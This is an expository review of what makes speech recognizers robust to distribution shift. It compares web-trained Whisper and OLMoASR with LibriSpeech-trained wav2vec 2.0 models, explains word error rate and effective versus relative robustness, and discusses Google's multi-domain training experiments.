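# Data diversity versus in-domain fine-tuning as the source of speech recognizer robustness

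## Benchmarks, fine-tuning and distribution shift in speech recognition

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written text. Dictation software, video captions, voice assistants and meeting transcripts depend on it. Since 2015 researchers have measured much of the field's progress on LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading books aloud. Deep Speech 2 (2015) reported an error rate of 5.3% for its system on the cleaner LibriSpeech test set, lower than the 5.8% it reported for people. By 2021 the best system's error rate on that set was 1.4%.

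*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) compared recognizers trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, with a human listener. Models that match or beat the human on LibriSpeech make roughly twice as many errors as the human on other recordings. Recognizers trained on varied audio from the web lose much less accuracy on those recordings. This may be because they were trained on far more hours of audio, because that audio covered more kinds of recording, or because nobody fine-tuned them afterwards on one narrow kind.

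### From sound to text

A typical research system receives sound as a list of numbers, 16,000 for each second. Software cuts the list into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each window in 80 frequency bands. A neural network called the encoder then turns these measurements into vectors, each of which represents a moment of sound in the context of the sounds around it. A separate step converts the vectors into letters, and two methods of doing this are relevant here.

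One method is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each time step, the network gives a probability to each letter and to a special "blank". The software merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so CC-A-TT, with hyphens for blanks, becomes CAT. Training adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that collapse to the correct transcript. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) explains that the prediction at one step does not depend on the letters already chosen. A CTC model therefore captures little about which word sequences are plausible, so developers often add a separate language model.

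The other solution is a decoder, a second network that writes the transcript one piece at a time. Each piece depends on both the encoder's vectors and the text so far, so the decoder learns a language model from its training transcripts. Two recognizers can therefore differ in robustness for reasons unrelated to sound. Radford's team suspects that a strong decoder accounts for part of its system's robustness, but does not say how much.

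### Word error rate

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). Scoring software lines up the recognizer's output with a reference transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections, then counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the reference is "she moored the boat at noon on Sunday" and the recognizer produces "she moved the boat noon on a Sunday". It substituted "moved" for "moored", dropped "at" and inserted "a". Three errors against eight reference words give a WER of 37.5%. Lower is better, and because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100%. For languages such as Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, researchers usually count characters instead and report a character error rate (CER).

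WER compares strings, so it also counts differences that nobody would call a mishearing. If the reference has "you're" and the output has "you are", that counts as two errors. Radford and colleagues run both texts through a normalizer before scoring. It expands contractions, turns spelled-out numbers into digits, converts British spellings to American ones and removes "um" and "uh". On several datasets this step cut WER by up to half. Because they had developed the normalizer by looking at their own models' output, they checked it against one from another project. Most datasets showed little difference, but on three of them their normalizer helped their own models noticeably more. *ESB* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2022), a benchmark that spans several kinds of speech, instead keeps punctuation and capitals, so a missing comma counts as much as a missing word.

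Word error rates are comparable only when they are computed with the same scoring scheme. Fine-tuning on a corpus teaches a model that corpus's spelling and formatting conventions as well as its acoustics, so some of the gain on the matching test set may come from learning those conventions.

### LibriSpeech and its contrasting test sets

According to OpenSLR, an archive of speech data, Vassil Panayotov prepared LibriSpeech from LibriVox audiobooks with the help of Daniel Povey. It contains about 1,000 hours of read English, of which some 960 are for training. Its two test sets, "clean" and the harder "other", are 5.4 hours each. Gandhi's team notes that the recordings have little or no background noise, that the readers show none of the rhythm of spontaneous speech, and that many of the books are old enough for their language to sound antiquated.

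Audiobooks form one domain, meaning a group of recordings that share a use, a speaking style, a channel or a recording condition. When the recordings a model meets in testing differ from those in its training data, the difference is a distribution shift. Researchers looking for such shifts keep returning to the same few collections:

- CHiME-6 comes from twenty dinner parties in real homes. *CHiME-6 Challenge* (2020) describes four friends at each, cooking, eating and chatting for at least two hours. Even the microphones close to the speakers pick up noise and other voices, as *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes.
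- AMI holds about 100 hours of meetings, available both from headset microphones (AMI-IHM) and from a single distant microphone (AMI-SDM1).
- CORAAL contains more than 220 interviews in regional varieties of African American Language, with speakers born between 1888 and 2005, according to ORAAL, the project that publishes it.
- Common Voice consists of volunteers reading sentences from Wikipedia into whatever microphone they own.
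- Switchboard is telephone conversation between American speakers, recorded at 8,000 samples a second, half the rate of LibriSpeech.
- TED-LIUM is made up of TED talks, with practiced speakers and a good deal of technical vocabulary.
- FLEURS covers the same sentences in 102 languages, with about 12 hours of speech in each, as Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *FLEURS*, set out. Three paid native speakers read each sentence, according to *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024).

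These collections differ from LibriSpeech in different ways. Common Voice and FLEURS are also read speech, but with different voices and equipment. TED-LIUM changes the speaking style under fairly good recording conditions, while CHiME-6 changes nearly everything. An average over all of them hides which change raised the error rate. Results labeled CHiME-6 can also come from different audio. *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports results from distant microphones, with 12 channels combined to clean up the sound. Radford and colleagues used the binaural recordings from the same parties, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

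### Three ways to train a recognizer

The oldest approach is supervised training on one corpus. Developers train a network to reproduce careful transcripts of recordings, then test it on a held-out part of the same corpus. They used to put much of their effort into fitting the system to the corpus. Gandhi's team found ten different recipes in use for the ten datasets in their study, all for the widely used Kaldi toolkit, each of which prepared the data differently.

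The second route needs few transcripts, which are expensive to produce. In wav2vec 2.0, the best-known example, developers first pre-train an encoder on audio alone, hiding stretches of the signal and training the network to tell the right content for each gap from decoys. Then they add a thin output layer and fine-tune the whole network on transcribed speech. Baevski and colleagues report strong LibriSpeech results from 53,000 hours of unlabeled audio and as little as ten minutes of labeled speech.

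An encoder trained without transcripts cannot produce them, so it must be fine-tuned on a labeled corpus, which has usually been the training portion of the benchmark itself. This further training on labeled data from the same source as the test set is called in-domain fine-tuning. Radford's team worries that the model will exploit quirks of that one source. They cite an example from image recognition, in which fine-tuning on the photo collection ImageNet raised accuracy there by 9.2% but did not improve average accuracy on seven other collections of natural images. The example does not show that fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the other collections, an important distinction for speech recognition.

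The third route is weak supervision. Developers collect audio that already has a transcript on the web, such as captions, automatically filter out the worst pairs, and train an encoder and decoder on the rest without checking each transcript by hand. The main example is OpenAI's Whisper, which Radford and colleagues trained on 680,000 hours of such audio. OLMoASR, from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, is an open counterpart. Such a model can transcribe as soon as training ends, without being fine-tuned on a benchmark. Developers may still do some tuning. OpenAI briefly fine-tuned Whisper to stop it from guessing speakers' names, but used a subset of the model's own broad training data.

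Researchers usually evaluate models of this third kind zero-shot, on a dataset whose training portion was not used to train them. Radford and colleagues argue that this tests machines under the same conditions as people. A conventional model trains on 960 hours of LibriSpeech before being tested on it, which a human transcriber does not do. On their account, the same test therefore measures different abilities in the two, and the machine's superhuman score reflects the easier one.

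A model tested "zero-shot" may still have trained on data similar to the test set. A web collection may well contain talks much like those in TED-LIUM, and OpenAI removed transcripts that overlapped with that test set because the risk of overlap seemed higher there. The problem is more obvious in mixtures of academic corpora, which may include the training portion of the dataset used for testing.

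### Effective and relative robustness

A recognizer that does well on dinner-party recordings may simply be better overall. To separate general accuracy from robustness, speech researchers have borrowed two measures from work on image classification. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models on ImageNet and several shifted datasets. They motivate the measures with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but its score drops 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

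Taori and colleagues handle such cases by asking what shifted accuracy one should expect from a given standard accuracy. They take ordinary models, 78 of them in their main fit, with no special measures for robustness, and draw a curve through the results. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write this baseline curve as

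β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where x is accuracy on the reference test set, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), expit is the inverse of logit, and w and b come from the fit. The transformation stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, and on that stretched scale the models fall close to a straight line. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the curve:

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ref(f))

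An ordinary model on the curve has ρ = 0. A positive ρ alone is not worth much, because a change to a model can raise ρ while making it worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a changed model f′ with the model f it came from:

τ(f′) = acc_shift(f′) − acc_shift(f)

A useful change makes both numbers positive.

Speech researchers report errors, so the subtractions have to run the other way. Treat accuracy as 1 − WER and let B be the WER that the baseline curve predicts on the shifted data. Then

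ρ(f) = B(WER_ref(f)) − WER_shift(f)

τ(f′) = WER_shift(f) − WER_shift(f′)

and a positive value still means "more robust". Anyone who keeps the original order and merely puts WER in place of accuracy gets negative numbers for good models. The logit also breaks down once WER reaches 100%, where "accuracy" is zero or less.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures can diverge. Suppose the curve for ordinary LibriSpeech-trained models multiplies the odds of an error by 12.25, with a slope of w = 1. For a model with 2% WER on LibriSpeech, the curve then predicts 20% WER on a set of shifted recordings, and for a model with 4%, it predicts 33.8%. Now consider two possible results of fine-tuning a broadly trained base model on LibriSpeech.

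| Model (invented numbers) | LibriSpeech WER | Shifted WER | Predicted shifted WER | ρ | τ against base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2% | 20% | 20% | 0 | – |
| Broad base model | 4% | 18% | 33.8% | +15.8 | – |
| After tuning, outcome A | 2% | 17% | 20% | +3 | +1 |
| After tuning, outcome B | 2% | 22% | 20% | −2 | −4 |

In outcome A, effective robustness falls from 15.8 points to 3, most of the way to the baseline, yet the model is better than before on both kinds of recording. Only outcome B is a real loss, because in-domain error falls while error on unseen recordings rises above that of the base model. This is acoustic narrowing. τ is the better measure for questions about fine-tuning because it detects this narrowing, whereas a drop in ρ does not.

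Another weakness of effective robustness is that it depends on the choice of reference test set, which matters when comparing LibriSpeech-trained and web-trained recognizers. Shi and colleagues compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a large collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. Each group scored relatively low on the other's test set, which lowered its predicted accuracy under distribution shift and made its actual accuracy look better by comparison. When Shi and colleagues based the prediction on two reference sets together, most of the advantage disappeared. For models trained on LAION, another web collection, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero.

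LibriSpeech is in-domain for one group of recognizers but not for the other, so the same inflation is likely in speech. This inflation does not affect the raw error rates on the shifted sets. If a web-trained model makes fewer mistakes on the dinner-party recordings, that result does not depend on the reference set.

Taori and colleagues chose image test sets whose labels people had reviewed, reasoning that an ideal classifier should then show no substantial gap between them. That reasoning does not apply to CHiME-6, a speech test set in which some words are inaudible to anyone, so a human score on the same recordings is a useful yardstick. The term "relative robustness" is also used more loosely in speech recognition. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a comparison between its web-trained models and separately built LibriSpeech models. Neither group of models was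 derived from the other, so the difference between them cannot be attributed to a single change.

### Size, breadth and the absence of tuning

Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more diverse datasets was the main thing that helped image models under natural distribution shifts. Size and diversity are separate explanations, and in speech there is a third, the absence of narrow fine-tuning. Whisper's training set has about 700 times as many labeled hours as LibriSpeech and covers many more speakers, accents, topics, channels and recording conditions. Whisper was also tested without narrow fine-tuning. A comparison of finished systems changes all three factors together, usually along with the architecture and the quality of the transcripts.

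To isolate the effect of dataset size, an experimenter can draw random subsets of different lengths from one collection and train the same architecture on each. The total amount of audio processed in training, including repeats, should stay constant so that models trained on larger subsets don't also train for longer. Taori's team ran a similar experiment on images, cutting ImageNet by factors of 2 to 32. Accuracy fell with the smaller sets, but effective robustness did not change. They caution that size might start to matter only in datasets larger than the full ImageNet, which their subsets could not test. Very small random samples of a broad collection also lose whole speakers and topics, so they differ from the full collection in breadth as well as size.

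Testing the effect of diversity requires holding the hours of training data fixed and varying the mix of sources. Pooling several corpora does not isolate that effect, because the pool is larger as well as more diverse. Likhomanenko and colleagues acknowledge that setting 80 hours of newspaper readings against 960 hours of LibriSpeech, as they do, is not a fair comparison of domains. Ngo's team comes closer to isolating diversity by changing only the data and keeping the architecture, training code and evaluation constant. Even then, a new source brings transcripts of a different quality and may include recordings that resemble the test set. If a model improves on telephone calls after training on telephone calls, the gain comes from coverage of that domain. Only a test domain missing from every training mix can show whether diversity helps with unfamiliar speech.

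Testing how fine-tuning affects robustness requires comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, using the same decoding and normalizer, on varied recordings that don't closely resemble the tuning data. A control should give the base model the same amount of further training on broad data. Otherwise, damage from a high learning rate or too many extra steps would look like damage from narrow tuning data. The base model must also be able to transcribe already. Models from the wav2vec family are therefore hard to use in this experiment, because they produce no text before fine-tuning and so have no earlier WER for comparison.

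The three causes may not be fully separable, even in principle. Fine-tuning on audiobooks also changes the breadth of the training data, but only for the last stretch of training. Any harm from fine-tuning could depend on how narrow the tuning data are, how long the tuning lasts, and how broad the earlier training was.

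## LibriSpeech-trained and web-trained recognizers compared on the same test sets

*Deep Speech 2* (2015) suggested that a general-purpose system had little room left to improve on clean read speech unless it adapted to that domain. But by 2021 the best word error rate on LibriSpeech test-clean had fallen from 5.3% to 1.4%, far below the human rate, while recognizers trained on LibriSpeech still made far more errors than people did on other recordings. Radford and colleagues begin by asking how a system can be better than a human on one test and worse on most others.

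Radford's team argues that people and LibriSpeech-trained recognizers perform differently because the test material is familiar only to the recognizers. If so, a recognizer with broad training and no LibriSpeech tuning should behave more like a person, doing worse than LibriSpeech-trained recognizers on audiobooks but losing less accuracy on other speech. The team used Whisper to test this, leaving open the possibility that humans and machines differ for some reason not yet understood.

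### How OpenAI gathered Whisper's training data

Whisper's training data contains 680,000 hours of transcribed web audio. Of these, 117,000 hours are speech in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours pair non-English speech with an English translation. The remaining hours, about 438,000, are English speech with English transcripts, which is some 450 times the size of LibriSpeech's training set.

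Many transcripts on the web are the output of other speech recognizers, and a model trained on them learns to imitate them. OpenAI therefore removed transcripts with signs of machine output, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. OpenAI also used software to compare the language of the audio with the language of the text. It dropped pairs whose languages differed, unless the text was English, in which case it used them as translation examples. It also removed near-duplicate transcripts.

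The team cut the remaining data into 30-second pieces and trained a first model on them. They kept some pieces without speech so that the model would learn to recognize silence. They then ranked the data sources by the model's error rate and by size, and inspected the large sources with high error rates by hand. Many of these had partial or badly aligned transcripts, or machine captions that the earlier filters had missed.

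Nearly all of this filtering targeted the transcripts. Radford and colleagues wanted varied audio because they expected it to make the model robust, but they saw no similar benefit in transcripts of varying quality.

### Two models with the same LibriSpeech score

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with 14 released models, all trained at least partly on LibriSpeech. For the closest comparison, they chose wav2vec 2.0 Large, which was pre-trained and fine-tuned on LibriSpeech's 960 hours, and Whisper large-v2, which has 1.55 billion parameters. Both have a word error rate (WER) of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's test-clean set. On 13 other test sets, wav2vec 2.0 Large averages 29.3% and Whisper large-v2 averages 12.8%.

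| Test set | Whisper large-v2 (WER, %) | wav2vec 2.0 Large (WER, %) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artie (part of Common Voice) | 6.2 | 24.5 | 74.7 |
| Common Voice | 9.0 | 29.9 | 69.9 |
| FLEURS, English | 4.4 | 14.6 | 69.9 |
| TED-LIUM | 4.0 | 10.5 | 61.9 |
| CHiME-6 | 25.5 | 65.8 | 61.2 |
| VoxPopuli, English (parliamentary speech) | 7.3 | 17.9 | 59.2 |
| CORAAL | 16.2 | 35.6 | 54.5 |
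| AMI, headset microphones | 16.9 | 37.0 | 54.3 |
| Switchboard | 13.8 | 28.3 | 51.2 |
| CallHome (telephone calls) | 17.6 | 34.8 | 49.4 |
| WSJ (newspaper readings) | 3.9 | 7.7 | 49.4 |
| AMI, distant microphone | 36.4 | 67.6 | 46.2 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 5.2 | 6.2 | 16.1 |

Whisper makes 55.2% fewer errors on average across 13 test sets. This figure is the mean of the relative reductions that Radford's team calculated for each set. On Common Voice, for example, the reduction is (29.9 − 9.0) / 29.9, or 69.9%. One of the 13 sets, LibriSpeech test-other, comes from the same kind of audiobook as the LibriSpeech training data, so it is hardly a test of distribution shift. Without it, the mean is 58.5%.

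This figure is a mean of ratios, so the newspaper readings, where the models are 3.8 points apart, count as much as the dinner parties, where they are 40.3 points apart. Dividing one overall average by the other gives a similar reduction of 56.3%. Some of the sets overlap, since Artie is a subset of Common Voice and the two AMI sets record the same meetings. Counting each pair once and leaving out test-other gives 57.9%.

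The choice of LibriSpeech model matters more. Another version of wav2vec 2.0, pre-trained on unlabeled audio from several domains and then tuned on LibriSpeech, has a WER of 2.6% on test-clean, almost as close a match to Whisper as the model in the published comparison. Its average WER on the other 13 sets is 23.7%, nearly six points lower than that model's. Whisper's mean error reduction against this version is about 44%, which is still large, but "55% fewer errors" describes one pair of models and not web-trained and LibriSpeech-trained recognizers in general.

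Whisper's smallest version, with 39 million parameters, has a WER of 6.7% on test-clean when decoding searches over several candidate transcripts, which is worse than *Deep Speech 2* managed in 2015. On the other datasets, Radford and colleagues found it roughly competitive with the best LibriSpeech model. With the simplest decoding, which takes the most likely output at each step, its WER is 7.6% on test-clean and averages 25.4% on the other 13 sets, compared with 1.8% and 23.0% for the best LibriSpeech-tuned model decoded the same way. The smallest Whisper model thus has high effective robustness, although it is less accurate on both test-clean and the other sets. This comparison shows that a LibriSpeech score is a poor guide to performance elsewhere when models have trained on different data.

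### The comparison with human listeners

The finding that LibriSpeech models make about twice as many errors as a human is based on one listener, whom Radford and colleagues label "Alec", the lead author's first name, in the legend of their plot. The plot shows WER on LibriSpeech dev-clean, the development counterpart of test-clean, against mean WER on Common Voice, CHiME-6 and TED-LIUM. LibriSpeech models that match or beat Alec on audiobooks make roughly twice as many errors as Alec does on the other three collections, while the best Whisper models come close to Alec on both measures.

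The average over these three collections depends heavily on the hardest, CHiME-6, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total for both wav2vec 2.0 Large and Whisper large-v2. The plot therefore mostly compares how well each recognizer transcribes dinner-party speech. The 95% confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in the single human listener's scores, not the differences between people. An unusually careful or careless listener would change the factor of two.

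As a second check, Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings to five professional transcription services. The one computer-assisted service had the lowest WER, 1.15 percentage points below Whisper's, while the four purely human services were only a fraction of a point below Whisper. This is better evidence that Whisper is close to human accuracy, but it does not bear on the factor of two, because the team did not run the LibriSpeech models on these recordings.

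*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British listeners with wav2vec 2.0 and several sizes of Whisper on sentences obscured by static or pub noise, some of which the speakers had recorded through a cotton face mask. According to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, people generally outperformed the recognizers, but the later Whisper large-v3 outperformed people in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them.

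Listeners who missed something tended to write a fragment of the sentence. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, while Whisper tended to produce a complete, grammatical sentence with wrong words in place of those it missed. Matching human WER therefore does not mean that a recognizer processes speech as people do. Some of Whisper's fluency comes from what its decoder has learned about text, and this fluency can hide a failure to recognize the sounds.

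"Human-level" robustness also depends on which humans are tested. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, played Arabic sentences over the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. At every noise level, blind listeners did best, followed by sighted listeners and then hearing-impaired listeners. The paper's error rates for its two sentence types don't average to its overall rates, so the order of the groups is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them.

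### Adding noise to LibriSpeech

Changing the test set changes the speakers, topics and transcription rules as well as the sound. Radford and colleagues also ran a more controlled test by adding either white noise or a recording of a busy pub to test-clean. They expressed the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio. At 10 decibels the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels the two are equal.

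At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, where the noise is very faint, many of the 14 other models beat Whisper, as expected given their training on LibriSpeech. Their lead disappeared as the noise grew, and all 14 did worse than Whisper once pub noise brought the ratio below 10 decibels.

The words, voices and reference transcripts in this test stay the same at every noise level, so formatting rules and unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain why one model's errors rise faster than another's. This makes the test the cleanest evidence in the paper for an acoustic difference, but it covers only one kind of shift, and an artificial one. *Deep Speech 2* had used test sets from CHiME, a public challenge, in which some sentences were read aloud on buses, in cafes and on streets and others had simulated noise from the same places. Its system trailed human listeners by a wider relative margin on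 the real recordings, so added noise may understate the problem.

The chipmaker NVIDIA trained two of the 14 models on a mixture of existing corpora that included LibriSpeech, so they don't fit a simple contrast between LibriSpeech and the web. The mixture was much like that of SpeechStew, a 2021 system trained on 5,140 hours from seven datasets. With little added noise, the two NVIDIA models outperformed all the others. The next-best model, tuned only on LibriSpeech, deteriorated faster than they did as the noise increased.

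The NVIDIA models also do well without added noise. The weaker of the two on test-clean, with a word error rate of 2.1%, uses CTC and has no text-generating decoder. It averages 12.0% on the 13 other sets, slightly better than Whisper large-v2's 12.8%. It beats Whisper on 10 of the 14 sets, by wide margins on telephone speech (8.2% against 13.8% on Switchboard, and 11.3% against 17.6% on CallHome). Whisper is better on CHiME-6, AMI's distant-microphone recordings, TED-LIUM and FLEURS.

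The comparison is uneven because the NVIDIA CTC model's mixture of academic corpora may well include the training portions of several of these test sets, while Whisper was not trained on them. Whisper also beat the NVIDIA model on all seven collections of long recordings, including full-length CORAAL interviews, although the NVIDIA model had won on short CORAAL clips. Part of that reversal may come from how software cuts long recordings into pieces and joins the results, rather than from robustness to sound. Still, the NVIDIA scores show that a recognizer can reach low error across many domains without training on web captions.

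### An open replication

OpenAI released Whisper's weights but not its training data, so nobody outside the company could examine what had made it robust. Ngo and colleagues tried to recreate the data openly. They started with 3 million hours of English audio from the public internet and 17 million transcripts. They cut the audio into segments and removed pairs in which either the speech or the text was not English, which left about 2 million hours.

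Three filters then removed low-quality transcripts. The first removed transcripts in which a line repeated the one before it, a common fault in machine captions that also misaligns the text with the audio. The second removed text mostly in capitals. The third compared each uploaded transcript with an automatic one of the same audio, and discarded documents that differed by more than 50% WER and individual segments that differed by more than 70%. About 1 million hours remained, of which the main models used 440,000.

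To measure what each filter contributed, the team trained a 39-million-parameter model on the data before and after filtering. Without any quality filter, the model averaged 37.2% WER over 14 test sets. Removing repeated lines reduced this to 22.7%, and using only the comparison with automatic transcripts reduced it to 20.7% while discarding more than half of the hours. Two million hours of varied web audio were therefore not enough to train a good recognizer. With poor transcripts, the small model did worse on average than wav2vec 2.0 Large, a much bigger network trained only on audiobooks.

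To measure effective robustness, Ngo's team plotted WER on test-clean against mean WER on five shifted sets (Common Voice, CHiME-6, CORAAL and the two versions of AMI). They used eleven LibriSpeech models as the baseline. The OLMoASR models have higher error than many of these on test-clean but much lower error on the shifted sets, and they lie close to the Whisper models on the plot.

| Model | Main training speech | test-clean (WER, %) | Mean of the five shifted sets (WER, %) |
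|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | audiobooks | 2.7 | 47.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, with more pre-training | audiobooks | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| OLMoASR, 39 million parameters | web | 5.1 | 35.1 |
| OLMoASR, largest (second version) | web | 2.7 | 22.7 |
| NVIDIA CTC Large | mixed corpora | 2.1 | 21.4 |
| Whisper large-v2 | web | 2.7 | 20.8 |

Ngo and colleagues collected their own data, wrote their own filters, trained only on English and got nearly the same result as Whisper. Whisper's robustness therefore doesn't depend on its foreign-language speech, its translation task or some undisclosed part of its training data.

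However, only half of the comparison is new. Ngo's team apparently reused the LibriSpeech models' error rates from the Whisper paper, since the figures match to the last decimal place. OLMoASR also uses Whisper's architecture and scoring setup, so the replication has any advantage these give.

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, describes all 21 of its test sets as unseen in training, but Ngo's team checked only one of them, TED-LIUM, for overlap with the training data. The team searched the training transcripts for matching ten-token sequences and found 286 contaminated transcripts among 17 million, which is reassuring for that test set.

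Both teams measure effective robustness against LibriSpeech alone, which overstates the robustness of models that did not train on it. A fairer comparison would add a second reference set of held-out web audio. Shi and colleagues used two reference sets for images, fitting a plane instead of a curve to models trained on each collection separately and on mixtures of the two in various proportions. Speech researchers would need a similar range of models to know how much of the vertical gap remains when both reference sets are used.

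### Could the text normalizer explain the gap?

Whisper's advantage could come from how the transcripts were scored, because OpenAI developed its normalizer on Whisper's own output and nobody had developed a normalizer on wav2vec 2.0's.

Radford and colleagues raised this objection themselves and rescored the models with a normalizer from FairSpeech, a separate project on racial disparities in speech recognition. On most datasets, the two normalizers changed the scores of Whisper and the other models by similar amounts, but Whisper gained noticeably more from OpenAI's version on WSJ, CallHome and Switchboard. The CallHome and Switchboard telephone transcripts contain many contractions, and OpenAI's normalizer treats "you're" and "you are" as the same. WSJ contains many sums of money, and OpenAI's normalizer converts "$68 million" and "sixty-eight million dollars" to the same form.

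Those differences are harmless, so it is reasonable for the normalizer to ignore them. If all three disputed results are excluded, along with LibriSpeech test-other, Whisper's mean error reduction rises from 55.2% to 61.3% over the remaining nine sets, because the three disputed sets are among those where its lead is smallest. The normalizer may well inflate Whisper's margin on telephone calls, but it cannot account for the overall gap.

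The zero-shot protocol also puts Whisper at a disadvantage, because Whisper was not trained on any of the 14 transcript formats, while the LibriSpeech models were trained on one of them. Some normalization is necessary for the score to measure how well a model recognizes speech.

### What else differs between the two groups

The performance gap is real, but this comparison does not show its cause because Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 Large differ in the amount and breadth of their labeled speech, the kind of transcript, whether they have a decoder, and whether they were narrowly fine-tuned. The scores of the other released models help separate the effects of some of these factors.

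The decoder's effect is the easiest to test, because several of the LibriSpeech models have a decoder and are still not robust. One encoder-decoder model from the SpeechBrain toolkit, which also uses a separate language model, has a WER of 2.1% on test-clean, the same as NVIDIA's CTC model. On the 13 other sets, the SpeechBrain model averages 33.1% and the NVIDIA model 12.0%. So a decoder trained on LibriSpeech does not make a model robust, and a model without a decoder can be robust if its training data are mixed. The difference is still large on CHiME-6 and CORAAL, which academic training mixtures usually lack. The SpeechBrain model has a WER of 79.5% on CHiME-6 and 44.9% on CORAAL, compared with 30.5% and 13.5% for the NVIDIA model. Radford's team suspects that a decoder trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of transcripts helps Whisper further, and these results do not rule that out.

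Transcript quality probably favors the LibriSpeech-trained recognizers, because LibriSpeech's transcripts are careful, while web captions are often wrong even after filtering. Whisper performs better despite this disadvantage, and the filtering experiments with OLMoASR suggest that better web transcripts would widen its lead.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of more hours of training data from the effect of greater breadth. In the image tests by Taori and colleagues, some models trained on extra data showed no positive effective robustness, so extra data of the wrong kind may do little. The wav2vec models provide weak evidence of the same pattern in speech. The model with extra pre-training on audiobooks and the one pre-trained on several domains have similar average error rates on the 13 sets, 23.0% and 23.7%. On the CallHome telephone calls, however, the multi-domain model has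 an error rate of 23.4%, against 29.1% for the audiobook model, though the two also differ in other ways. Both web-data teams also trained models on random subsets of their own collections, and Ngo's team trained one on academic corpora. These experiments are a more direct way to separate hours from breadth.

The evidence on fine-tuning is even weaker, because all the wav2vec models in the comparison finished their training on LibriSpeech. None could transcribe before that, so their scores can't show whether fine-tuning made them less robust. The NVIDIA models show that a recognizer can train on LibriSpeech and still be robust if it also trains on other corpora. The LibriSpeech models may be fragile because they finished on one narrow source or because they never trained on transcribed speech from anywhere else, and both explanations predict the same error rates in these comparisons.

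## Experiments that add domains to the training data

Researchers who train every model themselves can keep the architecture and training code constant and vary only the recordings, which they can't do when comparing released recognizers. In the most common experiment of this kind, they train a separate model on each domain and another on all the domains pooled, then test them on a domain that none of them trained on. If the pooled model performs best, the result shows that pooling helps, but not whether the improvement comes from the extra variety or the extra hours.

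### Google's pool of six domains

Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Domain-Invariant Speech Recognition via Large Scale Training*, tested whether one model could replace the separate recognizers that developers then typically built for each use. They pooled about 162,000 hours of English from six of Google's application domains: voice search (16,000 hours), dictation (18,000), other searches (1,000), speech to Google Home devices from across a room (8,000), call centers (1,000) and YouTube videos (117,000). To their knowledge, this was the most speech anyone had used to train a single model, though Whisper's training set four years later was about four times as large.

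Their system has an acoustic model, which maps audio to speech sounds, and a separate language model. The team used the same language model throughout, so any difference in WER comes from the acoustic model.

They kept one domain, telephone conversations, out of training. To find out which training domains it resembled, they compared the acoustic characteristics of 50 utterances from each domain. Call-center speech was the closest, followed by YouTube, and voice search was the furthest.

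| Test speech (WER, %) | Search and dictation model | Call-center model | YouTube model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search | 10.5 | 98.6 | 16.3 | 10.2 |
| Dictation | 7.7 | 97.8 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Dictation at telephone sampling rate | 8.2 | 24.1 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Call center | 25.4 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| YouTube | 54.9 | 97.2 | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| Telephone conversations (held out) | 31.4 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 20.9 |

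The pooled model made the fewest errors on the held-out conversations, and it matched or beat the single-domain models everywhere except on YouTube, where it was 0.4 points worse. The call-center model failed on dictation mostly because of the sampling rate. It had been trained only on audio with 8,000 samples a second, and its error rate fell from 97.8% to 24.1% when the team reduced the dictation recordings to that rate.

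The number of training hours does not explain how the single-domain models ranked on telephone conversations. The call-center model, trained on about 1,000 hours, did better than the search and dictation model, trained on about 34,000. Similarity to the test speech mattered more than the amount of data. The YouTube model did better than both, which Narayanan and colleagues attribute to the variety of its sources. But it also had by far the most hours, so either variety or quantity could explain its result.

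The 3.3-point gain from training on the full pool instead of YouTube alone is just as hard to interpret. The full pool has 38% more hours and five more domains, including the call-center speech that most resembles the test set. A model trained on only YouTube and call-center speech would have shown how much of the gain came from that resemblance, but the paper does not include one.

### Ten hours of telephone speech

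Training on many domains did not make up for the lack of telephone conversations in the pooled data. A model trained from scratch on 700 hours of such conversations, less than half a percent as much data as the pooled model used, had a WER of 13.5%, compared with the pooled model's 20.9%.

The team then fine-tuned existing models on telephone speech, adjusting every layer at a low learning rate and stopping early to avoid overfitting.

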